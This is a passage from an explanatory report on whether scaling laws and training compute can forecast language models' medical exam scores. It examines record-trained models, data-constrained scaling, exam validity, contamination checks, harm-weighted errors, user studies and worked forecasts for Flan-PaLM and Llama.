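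They then tested how well the models predicted death in intensive care and return to hospital within 30 days. The score was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the plots for return to hospital, the AUC rose from 0.679 with 1 million parameters to 0.740 with 9 million and 0.742 with 28 million. Models with 56, 109 and 256 million parameters scored between 0.739 and 0.747, which is level within the margin of error. (The paper's text gives the same range of scores for death in intensive care, apparently by mistake.)

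Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau beyond 28 million parameters to a shortage of data. Their training set has 268 million tokens, but by their scaling law, models of that size need more than 10 billion, at least 37 times as many. The clinical scores levelled off, and so did the loss, at about 0.85. Over the whole range, the AUC was nearly linear in the logarithm of the loss.

With far more data, larger models kept improving. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used records of 118 million patients from Cosmos, a database run by the medical software company Epic, which employs most of the researchers. They trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, at four compute budgets, and found exponents of 0.520 for model size and 0.512 for data. These are close to Hoffmann's equal split, but the best ratio was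 about 1,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Coded records therefore seem to follow a scaling law of the same form as text, but with very different constants.

The group used the law to plan three final models, called Comet, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, and tested them on 78 tasks. On most tasks, the largest matched or beat models trained specifically for that task. Its AUC for predicting return to hospital within 30 days was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. It did worse than specialised models at predicting every diagnosis tested in patients treated for high cholesterol, although performance on those tasks still improved with model size.

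For three groups of tasks, Waxler and colleagues also plotted the clinical scores against the training loss. The points followed smooth S-shaped curves, which were steepest at different losses for different tasks. They fitted the curves without the 1-billion-parameter model so they could test the forecast against its scores. They conclude that loss is a useful guide to clinical performance. However, the points came from only three model sizes, including copies saved partway through the two smaller training runs, and all the models had trained on the same kind of data. Loss also tracks language models' scores best under these conditions.

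### Predicting an event is not answering a question

The close link between loss and clinical scores in these studies may not carry over to exam questions, because the models were tested on a task very similar to their training. A model trained on patient records learns to predict what happens next to a patient, and is then tested on the same kind of prediction. Nearly all the tokens used to compute its loss are also medical, so other text has little effect on the loss.

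The AUC can also rise gradually where accuracy on a hard exam would stay at chance. A model gets an exam question right only if it rates the correct option above the most plausible wrong one. The AUC depends on how well the model ranks thousands of patients by risk, so small improvements in its risk estimates can raise the score by putting a few more patients in the right order.

For the man whose lips and tongue swelled after he started lisinopril, a model trained on patient records would receive codes for high blood pressure and the new drug. It could learn from other patients' histories that such swelling sometimes follows, without any information about bradykinin, which causes it. But it couldn't process the text of the exam question. A language model might be able to explain the mechanism but not give a good estimate of how often the swelling occurs.

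Even with perfect knowledge of medicine, a model that predicts outcomes from patient records would not reach an AUC of 1, because a patient's history doesn't fully determine what will happen to them. An exam question, by contrast, is supposed to have one right answer. So although the record studies are good evidence that scaling laws can work on medical data and can guide clinical prediction, they are only indirect evidence about how accurately a model answers questions.

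### When medical data run out

Zhang's plateau raises the question of what to do when there is more compute than data. The obvious response is to read the same text several times, but Hoffmann's formula treats every token as new. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for repetition:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

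U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and P is a constant. Repeated text still lowers the data term, but each extra pass adds to the penalty, which is larger for bigger models and smaller collections of text. Versions of the formula with more constants in the penalty, up to four, fitted the results better.

The group trained hundreds of models on web text, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes over the data. The fitted law implies that repetition eventually does more harm than good, and that a developer should then use a larger model and fewer passes. For 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, Hoffmann's formula gives 700 million parameters and ten passes, while the new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When the group trained both models, the larger one had a loss of about 2.88, against 3.02 for the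 smaller one. The larger model also did better on 19 other language tasks, although performance on these was also measured as a form of loss.

The penalty helps explain why the two record studies had such different results. Comet's largest model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens from a training set of about 136 billion, so training must have made about 12 passes through the records. The model had 0.007 parameters per unique token, while Zhang's largest model, with 982 million parameters, had 3.7. If P is the same for records as for web text, the formula gives Zhang's model a penalty about 500 times larger for the same number of passes.

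The formula doesn't fully explain the plateau. In Lovelace's experiment, the 2.2-billion-parameter model had even more parameters per token than Zhang's largest model, yet it still beat a smaller one. Patient records may contain fewer patterns that only a large model can learn. Weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, may also matter. Lovelace and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%. Zhang's group used only modest weight decay, so increasing it might have helped larger models learn more from the same records.

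A scaling law for average loss may predict that only a few passes over medical text are best, while a model may need to train on a rare fact hundreds of times to store it. The best number of passes could therefore be higher for exam accuracy than for loss, but Lovelace's group tested neither medical text nor accuracy.

### Borrowing a scaling law from another field

Fitting a new law for every field takes a lot of compute, and medical data are often private or scarce. Que's group tried to reduce the compute needed by adding a term, F / K^μ, to its formula. K describes how easily a model learns the new field, and depends on the loss on the field's text near the start of training and on how fast that loss falls. A short training run, using about 1% of the usual compute, is enough to estimate K. The resulting predictions were much less precise, however. When Que and colleagues fitted the law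 to four fields and predicted the other two, the average R² for specialist loss was 0.86, compared with 0.98 when they fitted all six directly.

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, attempt a bolder transfer, from general text to electronic health records. They start from the idea that a reversible change to the data, such as a new code for each word, destroys no information and should leave the exponents of a scaling law unchanged. An irreversible change, such as merging several words into one code, does destroy information. They measure what survives with

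ρ = I(X′; Y) / I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the information that the original input X gives about the target Y, and X′ is the changed input. The scaling law becomes

L = A / N^α + (B / D^β) × ρ^(−ν) + E + κ × (1 − ρ)^μ

When ρ is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. When ρ is lower, the model needs more data to reach the same loss. The minimum loss is also higher, so no amount of data can fully make up for the missing information.

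Experiments on text, images and speech supported both parts of the idea. Han and colleagues then used a law fitted to general text to forecast how language models would scale on health records, without training models at the target scale. This method works only if the difference between the two kinds of text resembles a loss of information. But health records also contain abbreviations, measurements and facts about individual patients that are mostly absent from web text, and a single number may not capture all these differences.

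The group reports recovering the data exponent β to within 3%, but an error that small can still matter at large scale. With Hoffmann's printed constants and 100 billion tokens, changing β by 3% changes the predicted loss by 0.07 to 0.08, which is more than the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. A forecaster could correct some of this error by adjusting the coefficient B with a few small training runs on the records. Converting the predicted loss into an exam score would also require test results from models trained on similar text.

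## Does a higher test score mean better clinical answers?

A forecast of a MedQA score would help a hospital only if models with higher scores also gave better clinical answers. Unlike clinical work, an exam presents one question at a time with a short list of options, one of which is correct. It also marks all wrong answers the same, however dangerous they would be for a patient. Researchers have changed each of these features and measured the effect on scores, and some studies also measured the effect on larger models' advantage over smaller ones.

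### Taking away the answer options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models from six developers in September 2026, using 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the licensing-style MedBullets. They compared a smaller and a larger model from each developer. When the models could see the answer options, the larger ones scored 8.7 points higher on average. The gap was 13.4 points on MedBullets but only 1.3 on PubMedQA, where the abstract supplies the facts.

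These pairs don't isolate the effect of size. Meta's smaller model, for example, is nine months older than its larger one, and OpenAI and Alibaba have not disclosed the sizes of their larger models. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore also tested an open model of known size from each of these developers. When these replaced the models of undisclosed size, the average lead fell to 7.2 points.

They then removed the answer options from every test except PubMedQA, whose answers are always yes, no or maybe. Each model wrote its own answers, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether they matched the official ones. A human expert who reviewed 50 of these judgments agreed with 49. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and all 12 paired models did significantly worse. The table compares accuracy on the same 2,576 questions.

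| Smaller and larger model | With options (%) | Without options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.4 and 89.8 | 49.9 and 65.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | 88.6 and 88.9 | 58.9 and 60.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3.7 Plus | 83.3 and 89.6 | 46.5 and 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 62.8 and 84.5 | 30.1 and 53.4 |
| Ministral 8B and Mistral Large 3 | 72.6 and 84.9 | 41.2 and 57.1 |
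| MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B | 78.8 and 86.1 | 38.8 and 48.5 |

Lucky guesses explain part of the drop. If a model knew the answers to 50.9% of the questions and picked one of four options at random for the rest, it would score 50.9 + 49.1 / 4, or 63.2%. Guessing therefore accounts for about 12 of the 31 points.

The other 19 points probably have several causes. A model can rule out some options, or recognise an answer it would not have produced unaided. Some exam questions also make little sense without their options, such as one from MedMCQA that asks for "the true statement" about a type of tooth. At least one model also seems to have reasoned less without the options. Qwen 3.5 9B, which used its reasoning mode in the multiple-choice test, processed about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and only 530 without them. The full drop therefore overstates how much of an exam score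 comes from the options.

The larger models' average lead grew from 10.1 points with the answer options to 13.4 without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple-choice tests make small models look closer to large ones than they are. Correcting for chance has almost the same effect as removing the options, since dividing 10.1 by 0.75 gives about 13.5. Lucky guesses therefore seem to be the main reason the options narrow the average gap, although individual pairs of models differ. Fitting a curve to chance-corrected accuracy already allows for this. The gap shrinks without the options if it is measured in odds, because the larger models' odds of a correct answer fell from about 2.0 times the smaller models' odds to 1.7 times.

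Removing the options changed some rankings too. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-OSS 20B with the options but 1.4 points lower without them. The two MedGemma models lost the most accuracy, perhaps because their medical training included many multiple-choice questions, though two models from one developer are too few to tell.

### Have the models already seen the questions?

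All of these questions are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. This problem, known as contamination, could distort the trend across model sizes as well as individual scores. Larger models can store more text, so part of their advantage might come from memorising more of the test.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for contamination by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. The judge accepted 26.8% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's reconstructions and 25.9% of GPT-5.6 Luna's, but only 9.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's. A model is very unlikely to reproduce a particular exam question by chance, so a success suggests that it has seen the question before. Models that reconstructed more questions also had higher accuracy (correlation 0.87), as one would expect if memorised questions were raising the scores.

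But a knowledgeable model could also infer the question from the answer options. In the invented question about the man with swollen lips, the options are histamine, bradykinin, aldosterone and angiotensin II. A doctor who saw only this list might well guess that the question is about a side effect of a blood pressure drug. The judge would accept that guess, because a reconstruction only has to test the same knowledge as the original.

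The model seems to have been able to infer most of the successful reconstructions from the options and textbook knowledge. Two AI raters inspected 120 accepted reconstructions, and both judged that 107 could have been inferred this way. Neither rater found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original question. The absence of such details is weak evidence on its own, because the instructions asked for a minimal question without invented patient details.

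A more direct check for memorisation was to give the models the first half of each of 180 questions and ask for the rest. Naming the test should help a model that has memorised it, but it made no difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, overlap with the true text averaged 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Only 14 of 4,320 completions matched the true text nearly word for word.

Accuracy also stayed high on questions that the models could not reconstruct, averaging 81.0%, compared with 88.4% on the others. Leaving out every reconstructed question would lower the average score by only 1.3 points. Some of the 7.4-point difference arises because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly.

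Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the larger models' lead either. On questions that only the larger model of a pair answered correctly, that model's reconstruction rate was 6.5 points lower than usual.

Memorised questions are therefore unlikely to account for most of the scores. Subtler contamination is harder to rule out, because a model might have learned a tested fact from an online discussion of the question without being able to reproduce the question itself. Measuring how much this raises scores would require access to the training data.

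Faulty questions also limit what we can learn from the scores. All 12 models missed the same 107 questions, and an AI audit judged the official answer to 65 of them wrong, outdated or open to dispute. No doctor has checked these judgments. Removing all 125 questions the audit flagged raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking essentially unchanged. Such flaws matter little for comparing models, but they lower the upper limit of a curve fitted to the scores.

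### From single questions to whole cases

A doctor who makes the right diagnosis but chooses the wrong treatment would get half marks on a two-question exam, despite not having managed the patient well. In *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) scored models both by question and by whole case. They collected 189 cases from Chinese licensing exams, each with two to four questions about one patient, and counted a case as correct only if the model answered every question correctly. The table compares the smallest and largest of the four Qwen2.5 models they tested.

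| | 3 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions correct | 74.4% | 89.6% | 15.2 |
| Whole cases correct | 48.1% | 76.2% | 28.1 |
| Whole cases expected if errors are independent | 48.4% | 76.2% | 27.8 |

The same answers show almost twice as large a gain when they are scored by case. Cha and colleagues point out that the gap between the two scores roughly halves, from 26.3 to 13.5 points, and suggest that larger models maintain their performance better over a whole case.

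Simple multiplication explains the change equally well. Of the 189 cases, 101 have two questions, 81 have three and 7 have four. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, the expected case score is

(101p² + 81p³ + 7p⁴) / 189

This is within 0.3 points of the true score for both models. The 32-billion-parameter model gets more cases right because it gets more questions right, with no sign that it is also more consistent.

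The study could hardly have found such an effect, because the researchers submitted each question in a separate conversation. A wrong diagnosis could not affect the model's later choice of treatment. In a continuous conversation, an early mistake might cause later ones, or new information might help the model correct it.

Still, the unit of scoring matters when judging whether scaling is worthwhile, because a curve that seems to flatten near the top of an exam can correspond to larger gains on longer tasks. Raising accuracy on single questions from 90% to 91% raises the score on three-question cases by about 2.5 points. Given their accuracy, the 3-billion-parameter model would have a 5% chance of completing a task with ten independent steps without an error, and the 32-billion-parameter model would have a 33% chance.

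### How dangerous are the wrong answers?

Most exams also give all wrong answers the same score. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies mistakes by their likely consequences. The researchers tested 34 models, with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, on 200 radiology questions in text form. A radiologist had labelled every option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. As part of their framework, called SaFE-Scale, the researchers also counted "dangerous overconfidence", meaning harmful wrong answers that a model gives consistently when asked the same question many times.

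Each model answered the questions under six conditions. The searches used Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.

| What the model received | Accuracy (%) | High-risk errors (%) | Dangerous overconfidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Also "clean evidence" from a radiologist | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Clean evidence and a distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
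| Passages from a single search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| A report from several rounds of search and reasoning | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| As many retrieved passages as would fit | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

Clean evidence raised accuracy by far the most, but no hospital could supply it in practice, because the radiologist who wrote it already knew the correct answer and was explaining why it was correct. For the lisinopril question, such a note might say that the drug slows the breakdown of bradykinin, which would leave the model little to work out. Wind and colleagues therefore treat the result with clean evidence as an upper limit on how much good evidence can help. Realistic searches raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 4.6 points.

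In the group's analysis, condition accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy, 45% in high-risk errors and 38% in dangerous overconfidence. Model family, such as Llama or Qwen, accounted for 9%, 8% and 17%, respectively.

Model size could still matter a lot. Each family contains models of several sizes, so differences between a small Qwen model and a large one mostly fall into the unexplained remainder, which is about as large as the share for condition. Two of the six conditions also included a note that pointed to the right answer, which inflates the condition's share. Clean evidence narrowed the gap in average accuracy between families from about 18 points, when the models had only the question, to less than 7.

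In the averages that Wind and colleagues report, the number of high-risk errors depended mainly on the total number of errors, which accuracy already measures. In every condition, between 40% and 47% of the wrong answers were high-risk. About 43% of the wrong options carried the high-risk label, assuming that no correct option did, so choosing at random among the wrong options would produce about the same share. The averages therefore only partly support their conclusion that accuracy is a poor guide to safety.

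Accuracy and safety diverged most clearly on overconfidence. Several rounds of search gave slightly higher accuracy than a single search, but raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%. A user who asked such a system again to check its answer would more often get the same harmful advice. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers, which uses more compute at answer time, changed accuracy and high-risk errors by no more than one point in any condition tested.

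All the safety figures depend on one radiologist's judgment. A second, less experienced radiologist agreed on the high-risk label for only 59.8% of the options, so the absolute rates are quite uncertain.

### Do exam scores track clinical performance?

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) examined whether models that do well on standard tests also do well on clinical tasks. They gathered 702 clinical-task results for 85 models from 168 published studies. For each task, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' results and their scores on standard tests. MedQA had the highest average correlation with the clinical tasks, at 0.59. Its average correlation with the other medical tests was much higher, at 0.81.

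The correlation depended strongly on the kind of task:

| Clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.52 | 7 |
| Managing a patient's care overall | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

MedQA best predicts results on tasks similar to its own questions. Many of the tasks counted as clinical were themselves exams, and 66% of the 702 results came from multiple-choice questions, which could make the overall correlation look too high.

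When human raters judged the answers, however, the correlation was 0.55, only slightly below the 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks. Noise may also have lowered the averages. Each task included fewer than four models on average. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so swapping two similar models changes it by at least 0.5. Kim and Yoon also estimated about 40% of the test scores because nobody had published them.

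MedQA scores correlated only slightly better with clinical performance than scores on non-medical tests did. The mathematics test GSM8K had a correlation of 0.54, higher than MedMCQA's and well above PubMedQA's, which was roughly 0.40. Much of MedQA's correlation therefore probably reflects general ability rather than medical knowledge. This supports the case for general scaling laws, since a model that improves at everything should also improve at medicine. But it makes an exam score less useful for choosing between two models of similar general ability.

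### The case for exams

*Medical LLM Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) argues that real clinical practice has little in common with licensing exams, and that researchers should check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) is more moderate and accepts exams as an early signal of performance, but not as proof that a model is ready for clinical use.

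There is good evidence that exam scores can serve as an early signal. Removing the answer options lowered the scores of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models by 31 points but mostly preserved the models' order. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores in the table above is 0.91, and the four best models came in the same order both times. The exam badly overstated how often the models could answer correctly without options, but it was a good guide to which models would do so more often. Such comparisons are easiest when the models differ widely, as these did.

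Exams also have practical advantages. The answers are fixed in advance, so the marks, unlike the radiologists' safety labels, don't depend on a rater's opinion. The complete multiple-choice run for the 12 models cost about $61. Fitting a scaling law requires results from many models, including small ones that could not hold a useful conversation with a patient, and a researcher could hardly afford a clinical trial of each.

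A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't pick bradykinin from a list of four is unlikely to explain the swelling to a doctor without the list, but picking it correctly doesn't show that a model could give that explanation. Exams also become less useful for comparing models as more of them approach the maximum score. All 12 models answered the same 47% of Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions correctly, so those questions couldn't be used to tell the models apart.

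### Advice without a list of options

Models with nearly perfect knowledge scores can differ widely on other clinical tasks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) presents 1,536 items that physicians wrote in Chinese, with marking criteria linked to published medical evidence. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but between 0.182 and 0.447 on scenarios based on real laboratory results, and their ranking changed.

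The models averaged 0.77 for picking out the relevant information in these scenarios, but only about 0.16 both for matching it to the right evidence and for making recommendations. The automated grader that marked the answers agreed well with physicians overall but less well on the use of evidence, so the marking could explain part of the low evidence score. Even so, the knowledge scores are too close together to predict differences as large as those on the scenarios.

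An open answer can also go wrong by leaving something out, which can't happen when the model only picks a letter. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. Depending on the system, following its advice could have led to severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For the man who reacted to lisinopril, a model might correctly name bradykinin but fail to say that he must stop taking the drug.

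Models can also lose accuracy when they have to ask for the facts. In *AgentClinic*, a model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient and orders tests before making a diagnosis. The cases come from MedQA, whose questions normally supply all of this information. GPT-4 diagnosed 51.6% of the patients correctly. Four models with 70 billion parameters ranged from 4.5% to 58.3%, so training made far more difference than size on this task.

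### When patients and doctors use the models

Further difficulties arise when real people use the models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or any other source they liked. Most people in the latter group used a web search or their own knowledge. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, named conditions that might explain them, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

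When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse at this than people who used other sources, and were no better at choosing what to do.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, but participants often did not include it in their final answer. They may have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad, since only 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct.

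Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a model that is better only at exams would not necessarily help users more, because these models already gave the right answers when given all the facts.

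Doctors don't always benefit from using a model either, though they can give it better information and judge its suggestions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reviews two randomised trials of GPT-4 with written cases. In one, 50 doctors scored 2 points higher on diagnosis with the model than without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). In the other, 92 doctors scored 6.5 points higher on patient-management decisions (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but took about two minutes longer per case. The benefit may have differed because of the tasks, the marking or the way the doctors used the model. No one could have predicted from GPT-4's exam scores which group it would help more.

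## Can training compute forecast a future model's clinical accuracy?

Within one family of models, a curve fitted to small models can forecast a larger model's medical exam score from its training compute to within a few points, if the small models score well above chance. For newer models, the same curve predicts scores that are much too low, because they perform better for the compute they use.

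### A worked forecast for Flan-PaLM

Krajewski and colleagues' direct law, −log Q′ = A / C^α, predicted the largest Flan-PaLM's MedQA score well from the scores and sizes of the two smaller models. If we fit the same curve to training compute, C, we can compare other models with it.

The compute in the table is 6ND, with 780 billion training tokens for every model size. The values match those Wei and colleagues list for PaLM and exclude the compute for Flan-PaLM's instruction training.

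| Flan-PaLM | Training compute (FLOPs) | MedQA (%) | Q′ | −log Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.74 × 10^22 | 35.4 | 0.139 | 1.976 |
| 62 billion | 2.90 × 10^23 | 46.1 | 0.281 | 1.268 |
| 540 billion | 2.53 × 10^24 | 60.3 | 0.471 | 0.754 |

The two smaller models fix the exponent:

α = log(1.976 / 1.268) / log(2.90 × 10^23 / 3.74 × 10^22) = 0.216

The constant A is then about 1.5 × 10^5. The forecast for the largest model is again 58.9%, which is 1.4 points too low but well within its margin of error. A straight line through the same two scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, predicts 57.4%, only slightly worse. Such a line would eventually pass 100%, so the S-shaped law is the safer choice over a wide range of compute. However, three models are too few to show that it is more accurate.

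### When the smallest model scores near chance

The same method fails for PaLM without instruction training. Its scores, from the smallest model to the largest, are 25.7%, 40.9% and 58.9%. The two smaller models give an exponent of 0.539, so the law predicts 71.3% for the largest, 12.4 points too high.

The problem comes from the smallest model, whose score of 25.7% on MedQA's 1,273 questions is 327 correct answers, about nine more than random guessing would give on average. This makes Q′ only 0.009, so its logarithm would change greatly if the model got a few more or fewer questions right. The table shows what the law would have predicted if the smallest model had scored differently.

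| Score of PaLM 8B (%) | Forecast for PaLM 540B (%) |
|---|---|
| 25.1 | 78.7 |
| 25.7 (actual) | 71.3 |
| 26.9 | 65.2 |
| 28.1 | 61.3 |
| 29.0 | 59.0 |

All of these scores except the last are within the sampling error of the actual score. If a score is 25% or lower, the logarithm is undefined, so the law can't be fitted.

More test questions would not solve the problem. MedMCQA has 4,183 questions, and PaLM 8B, the smallest model, scored 26.7% on them. The law predicts 70.8% for the largest model, which scored 54.5%. Even if PaLM 8B's true accuracy were at the top of its 95% interval, the forecast would be 12 points too high. PaLM 8B seems to have done worse than the trend of the larger models implies. One likely reason is the question format, since instruction training raised its MedMCQA score by almost 8 points.

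Krajewski's group leaves out models that score less than 5 points above chance, which would exclude PaLM 8B on both exams. The two remaining models are enough to determine the law's constants, but no larger PaLM exists to test the forecast. With the near-chance score included, a straight line is more accurate on MedQA, predicting 57.0%, which is 1.9 points too low.

### A newer model on the old curve

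Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024 and trained its 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, which is between the amounts used to train the two larger PaLM models. The Flan-PaLM curve predicts a MedQA score of 51.5% at that compute, but Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 67.5%, 16 percentage points higher. On the curve, a score of 67.5% requires about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 16 times the compute used to train Llama.

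How compute was split between model size and training data doesn't explain the gap. Hoffmann's published formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, between its predictions for the middle PaLM model (1.97) and the largest (1.92). Interpolating between Flan-PaLM's scores to that loss gives an accuracy of about 53%, almost the same as the forecast from compute. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the training text, which may explain much of the gap.

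The comparison also mixes two ways of answering. Nananukul and Kejriwal had their models reason step by step, whereas the Flan-PaLM scores in the table come from showing the model a few solved examples and having it answer directly.

The curve greatly overestimates the compute that later small models need. Qwen 3.5 9B, released in March 2026, scored 91.9% on MedQA. According to the curve, that score should take roughly 2 × 10^28 FLOPs. To use that much compute, a model with 9 billion parameters would have to train on about 24,000 times as much text as Llama 3.1 did. The exact figure is unreliable so far outside the fitted range, but no plausible error in the constants could explain so large a discrepancy.

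### Better data and training methods

Researchers often describe this kind of shift as algorithmic progress, meaning that developers get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. With that rate, the direct law becomes

−log Q′ = A / (6^t × C)^α

where t is the number of years since the models behind the curve. With Flan-PaLM's exponent, each year divides −log Q′ by 6^0.216, or 1.47. A model with the compute of the largest Flan-PaLM, trained a year later, would then score about 70% instead of 60%.

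Llama 3.1 8B provides a rough test of the estimated sixfold annual gain. It came out 21 months after Flan-PaLM and 27 months after the original PaLM, so the estimate implies a total gain of 23-fold or 56-fold, depending on the starting date. Its MedQA score implies a 16-fold gain. The estimate is therefore of the right order of magnitude for medicine, at least for this model, but the range is too wide for a precise forecast. The predicted score is 67.5% with a 16-fold gain and 73.5% with a 56-fold gain.

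The gain from an improvement can also vary with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOPs and by 4 at 10^25. If the benefit grew steadily between those points, the exponent of the direct law would be about 11% larger, so the new curve would be steeper as well as higher. A forecaster who applied the gain measured on small models to a large one would then underestimate the large model's score.

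The pace of progress also changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on this index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models. A forecaster who correctly measured the annual gain in early 2024 and projected it forward would therefore have underestimated later models.

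Reasoning models gain much of their ability in a stage that scaling laws for loss leave out. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pre-training. But the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers, which teaches it skills such as solving science problems. Two models with the same pre-training compute and the same loss could therefore get very different exam scores.

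Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders have typically overestimated their compute. Such errors can skew comparisons between developers that keep their compute secret. On the Flan-PaLM curve, assuming three times the true compute raises an accuracy forecast of 60% to about 66%.

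### More computation per question

Developers can also raise a score after training. When Singhal's group asked the largest Flan-PaLM to write out its reasoning before answering, its MedQA score stayed at 60.3%. The group then sampled 11 lines of reasoning for each question and took the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. This raised the score to 67.6%, almost exactly what Llama 3.1 8B later achieved. On the Flan-PaLM curve, the same gain would take nearly four times as much training compute.

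The same method added only about 1 point on MedMCQA, and on PubMedQA it lowered the score from 79.0% to 75.2%, so an analyst can't treat it as a fixed addition to training compute. Disagreement among the samples was also a sign of error. When Singhal's group drew 41 samples per MedQA question and let the model withhold the 45% of answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the remaining questions was 82.5%.

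Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, examined how such gains depend on model size and medical training. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two MedGemma models, which are Gemma 3 models with further medical training. They tried direct answers, step-by-step reasoning, a majority vote over five answers, and forcing the model to reason for longer. In the last method, if the reasoning fell short of a minimum length, they returned it to the model with an instruction to continue reflecting.

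The table gives each model's accuracy on MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and two other sources. The models answered without supporting text, even for PubMedQA, and each score has a margin of error of 1.2 points.

| Accuracy (%) | Direct answer | Step by step | Vote of five | At least 128 tokens | At least 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 76.9 | 58.1 | 80.1 |
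| Gemma 3 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 46.2 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning made the two smallest models worse. Forced reflection helped every model, but the 4-billion-parameter models levelled off at about 50%. At 27 billion parameters, medical training added 4.6 points with direct answers and 15.7 with voting, so a comparison that used only direct answers would have missed most of the benefit.

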